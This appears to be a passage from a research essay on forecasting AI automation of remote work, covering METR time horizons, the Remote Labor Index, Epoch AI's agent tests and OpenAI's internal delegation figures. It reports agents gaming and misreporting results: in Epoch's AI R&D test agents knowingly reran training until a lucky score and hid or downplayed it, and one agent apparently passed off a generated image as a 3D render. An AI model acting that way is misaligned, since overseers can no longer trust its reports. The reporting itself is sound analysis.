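| Doubling every 212 days, the average since 2019 | 16 hours |
| Doubling every 118 days, the average since 2024 | 43 hours |
| Doubling every 3.5 months, the pace of 2025 | 54 hours |
| First doubling in 3.5 months, each later one 10% shorter | 79 hours |
| Horizon reported in November 2026 | about 40 hours |

Cotra had first guessed 24 hours for the end of 2026, relying mostly on the long-run average growth rate, but later concluded that the latest year's growth would have been a better guide. In March, Cotra raised the guess to over 100 hours. METR had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once and four every time. Judging by the November figure, the new guess seems to have been too high, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

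Extrapolating the exponential trend since 2024 gave the closest forecast. The superexponential forecast was too high by a factor of two, which is within the measurement's uncertainty because the measurement relies largely on estimates of how long tasks take humans. Still, the doubling time does not seem to have shortened. Redwood Research put the 2025 doubling time at roughly 3.5 months, and the figure reported in November 2026 was 3.6 months.

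The AI 2027 model is harder to score because it forecast 80% horizons. For the four agents METR measured in late 2025 and early 2026, the 80% horizon was 10% to 26% of the 50% horizon. If that still holds, a 50% horizon of 40 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of 4 to 10 hours. Assuming AI doesn't speed up AI research, the model's superexponential curve gives about nine hours for November 2026 and its exponential curve gives just under five, both within that range.

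The forecasting model did worse when it included AI's help. By titotal's calculation, the median settings of Nikola Jurkovic, one of the two main forecasters, gave an 80% horizon of six weeks' work by mid-2026. No AI model came close to that. The forecasters had also erred in the code for this part. METR's original extrapolation was too slow. It reached a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in 2030, but at the present pace agents will get there in mid-2027.

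In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) compared the forecasts with horizons that OpenAI and Google had measured on their own employees' work. At 80% success, the AI 2027 scenario's horizon was more than 100 times as long as either company's. Another common method, which estimates METR horizons from Epoch AI's capability index, gave 26.7 hours for 1 September. That was 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies that OpenAI measured about 12 minutes.

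Some of this gap comes from the extrapolation, since 26.7 hours is well above the 4 to 10 hours that METR's own result implies. But even 4 hours is 20 times as long as 12 minutes, and most of that difference probably comes from the tasks. Employees' requests are messier than METR's tasks, and some may be impossible. If more than a fifth of the requests at every length were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon of any length. Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either forecast implied. If that continues, even an accurate forecast of METR's chart will be less and less useful for predicting how agents do on ordinary work.

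### Why growth might slow down

The most specific argument for a slowdown is that RL gave agents a one-time boost. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, estimated that the horizon was growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Threefold growth is one doubling every 7.6 months. If growth slowed to that rate now, the horizon would take 43 months to go from 40 hours to 2,000 hours, or one working year, and would get there in the middle of 2030 instead of 2028. Growth had not slowed this way by November 2026, but the forecast runs through 2027.

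Lifland claims that each doubling of the horizon will take a smaller increase in effective compute than the last, but not necessarily less time. If each doubling requires 10% less extra compute on a logarithmic scale (*r* = 0.1), the required increase halves after about 6.6 doublings, when the horizon has grown nearly a hundredfold. If the growth rate of effective compute also halved over that period, the last doubling would take as long as the first. Aschenbrenner and Erdil both expect growth in computing power to slow, so a trend that is superexponential in compute could be exponential or slower over time, unless AI speeds up research enough to compensate.

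Doublings might also become harder, since training on longer tasks is slower and has less data to draw on. Suppose that each doubling took 10% longer than the one before. Going from 40 to 2,000 hours would then take

$$3.6\times\frac{1.1^{5.6}-1}{0.1}\approx 25\ \text{months}$$

compared with 20 months for constant doublings and 16 for shrinking ones. For horizons of up to a working year, then, the shape of the curve changes the date by less than a year, while a return to the pace before 2024 would delay it by almost two. The shape matters much more to someone who thinks that automation requires a horizon of decades.

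Growth may also stop. Many technologies improve exponentially for a while and then level off, and scores on most AI benchmarks have followed an S-shaped curve. In 2025, titotal included an S-shaped curve among six that could be made to fit the data, with a ceiling of ten hours chosen for illustration. Moss's levelling-off curve fitted as well as the others. But many benchmarks level off because a score can't exceed 100%, and time horizons have no such limit. Something else would have to cause a ceiling, such as a kind of memory that agents never acquire. No ceiling has appeared on software tasks since 2025.

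### How long a horizon a job requires

To get a date for automation from the trend, a forecaster also has to choose how long a horizon automation requires. The two main forecasters behind the AI 2027 model chose very different lengths. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need an 80% horizon of a month and a half, and Lifland thought it would need ten years. Lifland's figure is 80 times as long, a difference of 6.3 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that puts their dates almost two years apart. Choosing between constant and shrinking doubling times makes less difference than that to the date for a one-year horizon.

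Opinions about the required time horizon also change quickly. In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three years to one. At the four months per doubling he estimated in an update with colleagues, that change alone brought the forecast date forward by about six months. Horizons this long also have no clear meaning. METR asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or do the whole job alone. METR can't tell from its self-contained tasks.

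By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues were no longer sure that any finite horizon would be enough, and they called the dispute over superexponential growth another huge weakness of the method. METR had already found that changing how quickly the doubling time shrinks could put the model's date for automated coding anywhere from 2028 to 2050.

They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. In the simplest version, the part of the uplift above 1 doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that the part above 1 was doubling every five months, and that full automation of coding would correspond to an uplift of 20. The wait is then

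$$5\times\log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1}\approx 21\ \text{months}$$

which ends in May 2028. This finishing point is easier to interpret than a horizon of several years, but the starting point is uncertain. Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4, which would shorten the wait to 13 months. A METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought its figures were too low. An uplift of 1.1 would lengthen the wait to 38 months. Lifland and colleagues were encouraged that uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave similar dates. But the same people chose the inputs for all three.

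For remote work in general, the required horizon might be much shorter than for automating a company's engineering. Participants in a hackathon on the economics of AI selected the tasks that people can do remotely from O*NET, a public database of American occupations. They adjusted their instructions to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash until its answers roughly matched about a hundred of their own estimates, then used it to estimate how long each task would take a person. By these estimates, about 80% of the tasks take eight hours or less, and few take more than a week. Assuming that horizons would double every seven months, the participants calculated that agents could stay coherent long enough to do more than 60% of the tasks in 2026 and nearly all by 2030.

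They called this ability "sequential coherence", and stressed that their dates applied only if there were no other obstacles. The estimates also depend heavily on how the database divides up a job. It can list teaching economic theories as one task, although a course involves months of lectures, questions and marking that have to fit together. For doing research and publishing the findings, the model's answers ranged from 40 hours to a year. The museum's migration might appear as a few short database tasks, with no indication that a choice made in one would spoil another.

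Software horizons also don't apply to every kind of remote task. In January 2026, METR reported that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research, partly because agents saw poorly. If that gap has persisted, a 40-hour horizon in software corresponds to a horizon of between 24 minutes and an hour for using office programs by sight. That shorter horizon would have to double five to seven times to reach 40 hours, which would take about two years at the present pace. Most of the O*NET tasks take eight hours or less, about a fifth of the best software horizon, so where agents still can't do them, the usual obstacle must be something other than their length.

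## How agents perform on professional remote work

Most tasks in remote jobs are shorter than agents' longest time horizons in software, but companies still pay people to do them. To find out why, several groups have given agents work that professionals had done for pay, or that their own staff do regularly, and had people judge the results. Agents still fall short of the professional standard on most of this work, but their scores have risen quickly, so people can cite these results to support forecasts of either slow or fast progress.

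### Using a computer by sight

When METR compared time horizons across different kinds of work in July 2025, agents had far shorter horizons on tasks that required using menus and buttons on a screen than on software tasks. The gap was still large in January 2026. A coding agent can work almost entirely in text, but an agent that edits videos or updates customer records has to look at a picture of the screen, decide where to click, and look again.

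OSWorld 2.0, the successor to the test of two-minute computer tasks that Ho cited, has tasks that take agents much longer. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra scored 72.6% on the tasks that work offline and took roughly 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2%. The scores include partial credit, so Astra may have fully completed fewer than 72.6% of the tasks. They also don't show how much of METR's gap has closed, because that would require knowing how long the tasks take humans.

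Agents originally struggled partly because they couldn't see screens well, and their vision has clearly improved. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can locate a button or icon in a screenshot of professional software, Astra scored 92.7%, up from 76.9% for Sol. Scores on whole office tasks are lower but rising faster. On AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work, Astra scored 41.4%, more than double Sol's 18.1%.

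OpenAI also has a private set of database migrations, which is the closest of these tests to the museum's job. Astra scored 63.9% on it, and Sol scored 42.7%. Astra can also send the user a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer, as the museum's engineer did while the membership manager was away. OpenAI gives examples of this but no success rate. It is harder to notice that a question is needed, and the museum's files would not have shown that one was.

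### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index comes closer than computer-use tests to showing whether anyone would pay for an agent's work, because nearly all of its projects are work that freelancers had already done for clients. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released it in October 2025. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report that they recruited 358 experienced freelancers and bought samples of past work for an average of $41 each. After discarding unsuitable projects and adding some from other sources, they had 240.

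Each project consists of a written brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. The agent gets the brief and the files. One client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another wants a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The professionals reported spending an average of 28.9 hours per project, with a median of 11.5 hours. The average price was $633 and the median was $200.

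Three people compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether the agent succeeded. It succeeds if its work satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent succeeds. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional.

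The judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time. This sounds reassuring, but nearly all the work they saw was bad. Two judges who each accepted a random 3% of it would also agree at a rate of

$$0.97^2+0.03^2\approx 0.94$$

so the figure says little about whether judges recognise the same work as good. Judges also spent only 11 minutes on each comparison on average, which may be too short to find a subtle fault in 30 hours of work.

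Manus, the best agent in the first round, had an automation rate of 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the results for later models.

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus, October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

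Fable 5 has had two successors since then, so 15.8% is probably no longer the best agents can do. That figure is based on 240 projects and has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

The automation rate rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in less than eight months. It doubled about every three months, slightly faster than the latest growth in METR's time horizons. A percentage can't keep doubling, so extrapolating the odds of success is more sensible. Those rose from about 1:39 to 1:5.3. If they grew by the same factor over another eight months, the automation rate would reach about 58%. Someone who expects short timelines could reasonably see the index as another benchmark that looked hopeless just before agents began to solve it.

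But not all the improvement came from better models. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the first agents had only an hour per project and little of the relevant software. By the time Fable 5 was tested, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. More time was not enough by itself, since Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after the time limit was raised. Comparing Opus 4.8 with Fable 5 better isolates the effect of the model, because both worked in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold. The automation rate nearly doubled from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, although Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project instead of $50 to cover its higher price per token.

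Someone who expects slow progress would point to the 202 projects that Fable 5 failed. The first projects that agents completed may also have been unusually easy or cheap. Manus succeeded at 2.5% of the 240 projects, but these accounted for only 1.2% of the total cost ($1,720 of $143,991).

The standard is high, though. A second freelancer given the same briefs would presumably fall short of the first on some of them, so an agent as good as a typical freelancer would score well below 100%. An agent can also be useful long before a client would accept its work unchanged, if a professional can finish the job from there faster than they could do it from scratch.

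### Why the projects fail

When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they took a professional, each model's success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as the hours increased. METR's method can't produce a time horizon from this pattern, because an agent with a 16% chance of success at every project length never reaches the 50% the method requires. The Center for AI Safety therefore reports no time horizon for the index.

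The kind of work matters much more than the length of the project. Current models can't transcribe music or play-test a real-time game to a professional standard, though a skilled person can do either quickly. Yet models can produce some digital art and code in minutes when a person would need hours. Longer projects may still be harder within a single kind of work, as they are in software, but 38 successes spread over 23 kinds of work are too few to tell.

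Scores on other tests of paid work don't track task length either. Brand and Burnham compared the index with GDPval, OpenAI's collection of tasks from 44 occupations, and with APEX-Agents, a test of professional services work from the company Mercor.

| Test | Kind of work | Average human time | Best score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and law, with many irrelevant files | 2 hours | 30% |
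| GDPval | Mostly research and writing, with only the relevant files | 7 hours | 74% |
| Remote Labor Index | Mostly design, video, audio and 3D models | 29 hours | 4% |

Agents succeeded on the shortest tasks less than half as often as on tasks more than three times as long. Having to sort through irrelevant files may explain part of this gap, but Mercor's experts also revised their tasks to make them harder for models, and the three tests define success differently.

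Mazeika and colleagues reviewed about 400 evaluations of the first agents tested on the Remote Labor Index to see what went wrong. They found poor quality in 45.6% of the deliverables, missing parts in 35.7%, corrupt or unusable files in 17.6%, and inconsistencies in 14.8%. Some deliverables had more than one of these problems. One agent supplied an 8-second video instead of an 8-minute one. Others drew a house that changed appearance from one view to the next.

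Some of these failures are in file handling, and better scaffolds can partly fix them. For example, a critic agent that opens every file should catch an empty one or a video that ends after 8 seconds. Many of the other failures come from poor vision. Mazeika and colleagues found that agents often couldn't check their own work in architecture, game development and web design, where someone has to look at the result from several angles or try it out. More time won't help an agent correct two drawings if it can't see that they show different houses.

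The mid-2026 examples suggest that judgment becomes the problem once an agent delivers complete files. Fable 5's engagement ring was much better than earlier attempts, but up close it had crudely rounded prongs that a jeweller would not have accepted. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture that was supposed to be a render of its 3D model. The picture came from an image generator, and the 3D model was a crude, untextured shape. Either the agent missed that the picture had to match the 3D model, or it tried to pass the picture off as a render.

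These results are mixed evidence for both sides. Agents often failed because they lacked visual skill, which counts against the premise that they mainly lack long-horizon agency and supports Besiroglu's longer list of missing abilities. But the results don't suggest that length was the obstacle on multi-day projects, which fits less well with Besiroglu and Erdil's emphasis on long-term coherence. Visual skills are also improving fast. OpenAI reports that Astra scores 95.9% on BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, up from 83.3% for Sol.

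### Whether AI can tell good work from bad

The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human judges with an agent that opened both deliverables and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. It adjusted the AI judge to match human verdicts on older models, then tested it on two new models.

| Agent | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
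| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

Even if the AI judge accepted everything that people did, more than half of the work it accepted from Opus 4.8 was work that people had rejected:

$$\frac{18.8-8.3}{18.8}\approx 56\%$$

The share was at least 65% for GPT-5.5. A judge has to open the 3D project and inspect its shape to catch the faked bathroom picture. An AI judge that uses design software badly is likely to miss the same faults as the agent that made them. METR's 2025 comparison of human and automatic scoring found a similar gap on software tasks.

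This matters for training as well as measurement, since the *AI 2027* scenario relies on models to grade subjective work. If a company had trained Opus 4.8 on this judge's verdicts, it would have rewarded bad work more often than good. Training could still succeed with a judge that is too generous but ranks attempts correctly, because RL depends on how each attempt compares with the others. The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, but RL would need it to rank 60 attempts at the same ring by the same model, which is harder.

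### What self-contained projects leave out

In all three tests that Brand and Burnham reviewed, the agent receives one set of instructions, works alone, and hands in one set of results. It can't show the client a draft or learn halfway through that the client wanted something else. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also supply only the information the agent needs, so it never has to find out which of a company's files or policies apply. APEX-Agents adds irrelevant files, but its tasks are still separate from the rest of a business.

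The Remote Labor Index also excludes projects that involve talking to a client or working in a team, projects whose results take time to appear, and back-end programming, which its viewing software couldn't display. The museum's migration would be excluded both because it is back-end work and because it depends on a conversation with the membership manager. An agent could therefore have an automation rate of 100% on the index and still be unable to do the migration.

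Brand and Burnham therefore expect agents with high scores to change professions rather than replace them. People would spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning them, handing them to agents and checking the results, as has already happened in programming. People would still handle much of the difficulty of a long job, because they would divide it up and notice when the parts no longer fit together.

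The missing context matters less for freelance work than for a permanent job. Brand and Burnham note that freelancers often receive a clear brief and know little about the client's business. If agents became reliable at such projects, employers would have a reason to write more of their work as briefs. That would help most with jobs that are easy to divide, such as producing a set of product pictures, and least with jobs where the brief changes every few days.

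ORGWorld, a newer test, puts agents in a simulated nine-hour workday where they must handle changing responsibilities and follow an organisation's rules without constant direction. According to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models tested completed fewer than 20%. The wide gap between the best model and most others fits the view that frontier models are gaining this ability quickly.

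A day is still much shorter than the museum's job. If an agent had a 69.6% chance of getting through each day and could never repair a failed one, its chance of getting through ten in a row would be

$$0.696^{10}\approx 2.7\%$$

An agent would do better if it could correct its earlier mistakes, and might do worse if those mistakes spread, as the museum's date format did.

### Agents at Epoch AI

Epoch AI has tested agents on work its own employees do, including planning research projects and designing graphics. Its staff can judge the results by the standards they apply to each other's work, and the tasks come with the context and tools of a real office. The project began with Anson Ho's attempt in February 2026 to automate parts of his own job. The agents failed every task, though Ho forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

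*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best in October, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average across five kinds of task. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to an agent. Every task that scored 65% still failed, because a manager would have rejected the result or sent it back.

The agents did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to learn from, but put so much information into a chart that it was hard to read. In a pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing so few tokens that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models, whereas an experienced researcher would have suspected the set-up first.

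A 65% score doesn't show how close agents are to automating the work. They may have met the easiest requirements first, but they don't necessarily have far to go. Suppose a task has ten requirements and an agent meets each independently. At 65% per requirement, it meets all ten about 1% of the time, and at 93%, about half the time. An agent could therefore go from almost never producing acceptable work to often producing it without an unusual jump in its average score. Hong and colleagues expect economic effects to arrive in a similar way, as agents pass the human standard on one task after another.

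Fable 5.1 could already make an acceptable basic chart on the first try most of the time, so Epoch began automating that step in its daily work and removed the task from the test. This is sensible for a test of what agents still can't do, but it keeps scores down. If Epoch drops each task once agents master it, agents will keep scoring poorly while the test covers a shrinking range of work.

In November, Epoch repeated the exercise with six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the employee standard, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's capability index (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). This is good evidence that a high general score is not enough to make an agent a competent employee. It is weaker evidence about remote work as a whole, because Epoch is one small research organisation whose staff write, design and plan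 experiments. Many remote jobs have looser standards than Epoch's, and some have stricter ones.

### Open-ended research

In two further tests, agents had days to work or thousands of dollars of computing time, and were asked to discover something new. Most remote jobs don't require new discoveries, but these tests show what agents do when an approach fails and nobody tells them what to try next.

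Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers. One was about controlling the personas of language models, and the other about detecting when a model for tabular data is given inputs unlike its training data. For each question, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented chips and access to the open web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

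The agents did all the engineering on the six-day project. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. People stepped in only to fix a fault in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed a dozen collaborators beforehand, and the agents did better at this work than most of them had predicted. Of the 11 who answered a question about errors, 9 expected the agents to get stuck on ones they couldn't resolve.

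The research itself was poor. On a scale where 6 is a strong accept, the papers scored 2 and 1. The agents had started with ideas much like those of the human authors, but dropped them after tests on small, hand-picked datasets. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. Both gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction again, though each finished with more than half its model budget unspent. Both papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, which at a real conference would have meant rejection without review.

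Lifland counts knowing when to switch approaches as part of long-horizon agency. The agents abandoned approaches for bad reasons, then kept to a weak one despite repeated criticism. An AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. The reviewer found many of the faults that the human experts later found, but it listed the fatal ones alongside minor ones, and the agents gave them similar weight.

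Kirgis and colleagues suggest that such reviewers could help train better research agents with RL, if they can recognise good work. The reviewers look more promising than the overly generous judge on the Remote Labor Index. But both papers they reviewed were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally accurate.

There were only two questions. The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers. Two of the leading authors, Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, were already sceptical of fast automation. Kirgis and colleagues published what they could of the papers, reviews and logs so that others could check their conclusions. A rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold reproduced nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model and scaffold probably doesn't explain them.

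*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time to find a better way of training a model after pretraining. The test had a clear numerical score, so its results don't depend on a reviewer's taste. Epoch compared the agents' methods with a recent human one, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the human method.

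On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But its method also slowed training, and with equal training time it achieved 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

Newer models had probably read about the human method in training, but they still couldn't match its results. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the method. Fable 5.1 also tried to build it, but gave up after several experiments went badly. A lack of good ideas can't explain this, because the method was known to work. Getting an idea to work involves judging whether a bad result means that the idea is wrong or that the first attempt was clumsy. Kirgis and colleagues saw the same tendency to give up too early, and METR's researchers found a similar weakness in judgment when they asked models to design evaluations.

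Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research. They also call progress exceptionally fast and say that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. Erdil's side can cite the first judgment, and the AI Futures Project can cite the second. One round of testing can't show how soon agents will match the human method, and Epoch plans to repeat the tests.

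Both agents also made their results look better than they were. They reran almost identical training runs until one scored higher by chance, and their records show that they knew what they were doing. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol didn't report them. Epoch's researchers had to check every result themselves. A museum that received its membership records with a similar report would also have to check the work, and could lose much of the time it hoped to save.

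## What happens when AI companies delegate their own work

AI companies are better placed than other employers to hand remote work to agents, because they have models that nobody else can use yet, staff who know how to instruct them, and a strong commercial reason to automate their own research. If agents can work alone for weeks, these companies should be among the first to notice. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google published figures on how their employees use agents, and METR reported on eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic.

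### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI published *Research acceleration* on 6 September 2026 and a sequel with the same main title on 18 November. The tasks were real requests that the company's researchers had made to coding agents during their work. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

For the September study, OpenAI had an AI agent judge whether each task had succeeded. It grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need, and left out those whose outcome was uncertain, which probably removed some of the messiest work. The AI judge may also have been too lenient, since the one tested on the Remote Labor Index accepted more than twice as much work as people did.

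The November study reports how often agents finished a task without anyone stepping in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the rates, which OpenAI calculated with an updated method.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's formula can turn these rates into a rough time horizon. The middle of each band, on a scale of doublings, is 2.8 hours and 5.7 hours. In October the log-odds of success were ln(46/54) = −0.16 in the shorter band and ln(35/65) = −0.62 in the longer one, so doubling the length of a task lowered them by 0.46. The 50% horizon is therefore about

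$$2.8\times2^{-0.16/0.46}\approx2.2\ \text{hours}$$

The same calculation for March gives about 50 minutes, so the horizon doubled roughly every five months, though this is a crude estimate from only two data points. That is slower than the 3.6-month doubling on METR's latest tasks but still fast, and it comes from work that people wanted done.

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. From 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded unassisted at 79% of requests to monitor training runs for problems, but at only 25% of requests to write code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. The low score is surprising because agents do so well on programming benchmarks. Programs can test serving code too, so the difference between verifiable and messy work doesn't obviously explain the low score.

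### The "research intern"

In September OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. It defined this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Gear Live (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition and graded the result itself.

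The claim can be consistent with a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours, because the definition doesn't specify a success rate and allows a person to help. In the six months before the September study, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully involved at least one human intervention.

Extending the October line to 24 hours of work, or three working days, gives an unassisted success rate of about 17%. If that is roughly right, agents can finish some well-defined multi-day tasks alone and more with supervision, which is enough for OpenAI's claim to be true. Without supervision, though, they would usually fail at tasks of this length.

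The amount of time that agents spend working is easier to misread, because many short tasks done in parallel can add up to days of work without showing long-horizon agency. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for each day of human work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) gives an October average of 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day. That is about 46 hours of running time a day for each researcher, which is possible only if several agents run at once. More than two thirds of researchers had average daily peaks of at least four agents running at the same time.

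OpenAI also sorted the agents' output into six phases of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Output grew in every phase between January and August, but high-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of the tokens. Counting tokens somewhat understates planning, because a decision takes fewer words than the code that carries it out. OpenAI said people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

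### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

Naam argues that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do on work like this. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons Naam infers from Epoch AI's capability index are 33 times as long as the one measured inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as Google's. The Google data come from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

OpenAI's internal 80% horizon is about 12 minutes by Naam's figures, so the ratio of 33 works out as

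$$33\times12\ \text{minutes}=396\ \text{minutes}=6\ \text{hours}\ 36\ \text{minutes}$$

According to the index, agents should succeed four times out of five at tasks that take a person most of a working day. When OpenAI's researchers gave agents real work, the agents succeeded that often only on tasks of about 12 minutes. Google's internal horizon is about 9 minutes, compared with a little over 6 hours from the index.

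These ratios compare each company's figure with a benchmark estimate for matching models, whereas Naam's ratio of 133 uses the best model available on 1 September. About a factor of four in Naam's ratio therefore comes from the choice of model rather than from how messy the work is.

The rates in the table give a similar answer. Extending the lines to 80% success puts the horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October, an increase of less than a third in seven months, while the 50% horizon more than doubled. The 80% figures are especially rough because they come from extending a line drawn through tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. But they suggest how Naam can find slow progress in data that OpenAI presents as rapid progress, since agents became much more likely to finish long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

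One of Naam's three objections to the comparison is that Epoch AI's index may be the wrong measure, since its general score has to be converted into hours. But using METR's results directly doesn't remove the gap. If METR's November horizon of about 40 hours corresponds to 4 to 10 hours at 80% success, the converted figure of 6 hours 36 minutes is well within that range.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That could explain part of the 133, which uses the best model from any company, but not the 33 or the 41, which use matching models. Naam complains that Anthropic has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's, so outsiders can't calculate the same ratio for its staff.

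The last objection is that some requests are impossible. If 30% of OpenAI's requests were impossible at every length, agents in October would have completed 66% (46/70) of the possible tasks in the shorter band and 50% (35/70) in the longer one. Their 80% horizon on possible tasks would be about 1 hour 20 minutes instead of 16 minutes. But about half of all requests would have to be impossible to bring the horizon above four hours. Among monitoring requests, at most 21% could have been impossible, because agents completed 79% of them.

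The two measures may also be based on different people. METR's human times are for newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers on METR's own code. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who know its code, 12 minutes of their time might equal 1 to 3.6 hours on METR's scale. The gap would then shrink from 33-fold to about 2- to 7-fold. An employer deciding what to delegate should still use the shorter figure, because the alternative to an agent is usually someone who already knows the job.

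### What researchers choose to delegate

A benchmark gives every agent the same tasks, but OpenAI's researchers decide each day what to delegate. As agents improve, people trust them with harder work, so success rates can stay flat or even fall. People also learn which requests agents handle well, which raises the success rate even if the agents haven't changed.

Suppose a team delegates only monitoring, where agents succeed 79% of the time, and serving code, where they succeed 25% of the time. If monitoring grows from 20% to 40% of the requests, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 47%, even though the agents have not improved. That rise is nearly half as large as the one OpenAI reported for tasks of two to four hours.

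OpenAI warned in November that changes in what researchers delegate might have affected its figures. These changes may have hidden progress, since the September study found that researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks over time. Sorting tasks by length corrects for only part of this, because one three-hour task can be much harder than another. Giving October's agents the requests from March would separate changes in the agents from changes in the tasks, although many of those requests would depend on code that has since changed.

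The same problem affects Naam's finding that OpenAI's horizon grew slowly between June and October. If researchers were giving agents harder 12-minute tasks in October than in June, the agents improved faster than the horizon did. If researchers had become better at not giving agents tasks they would fail, the agents improved more slowly than the horizon did.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

At Anthropic, METR tried to measure the results of research rather than success on individual tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

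METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

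That figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's older scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than others. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone can still support the argument that there was one jump and no lasting change in pace. Adding the models that Anthropic uses internally makes this much harder to argue, but outsiders can't test those models.

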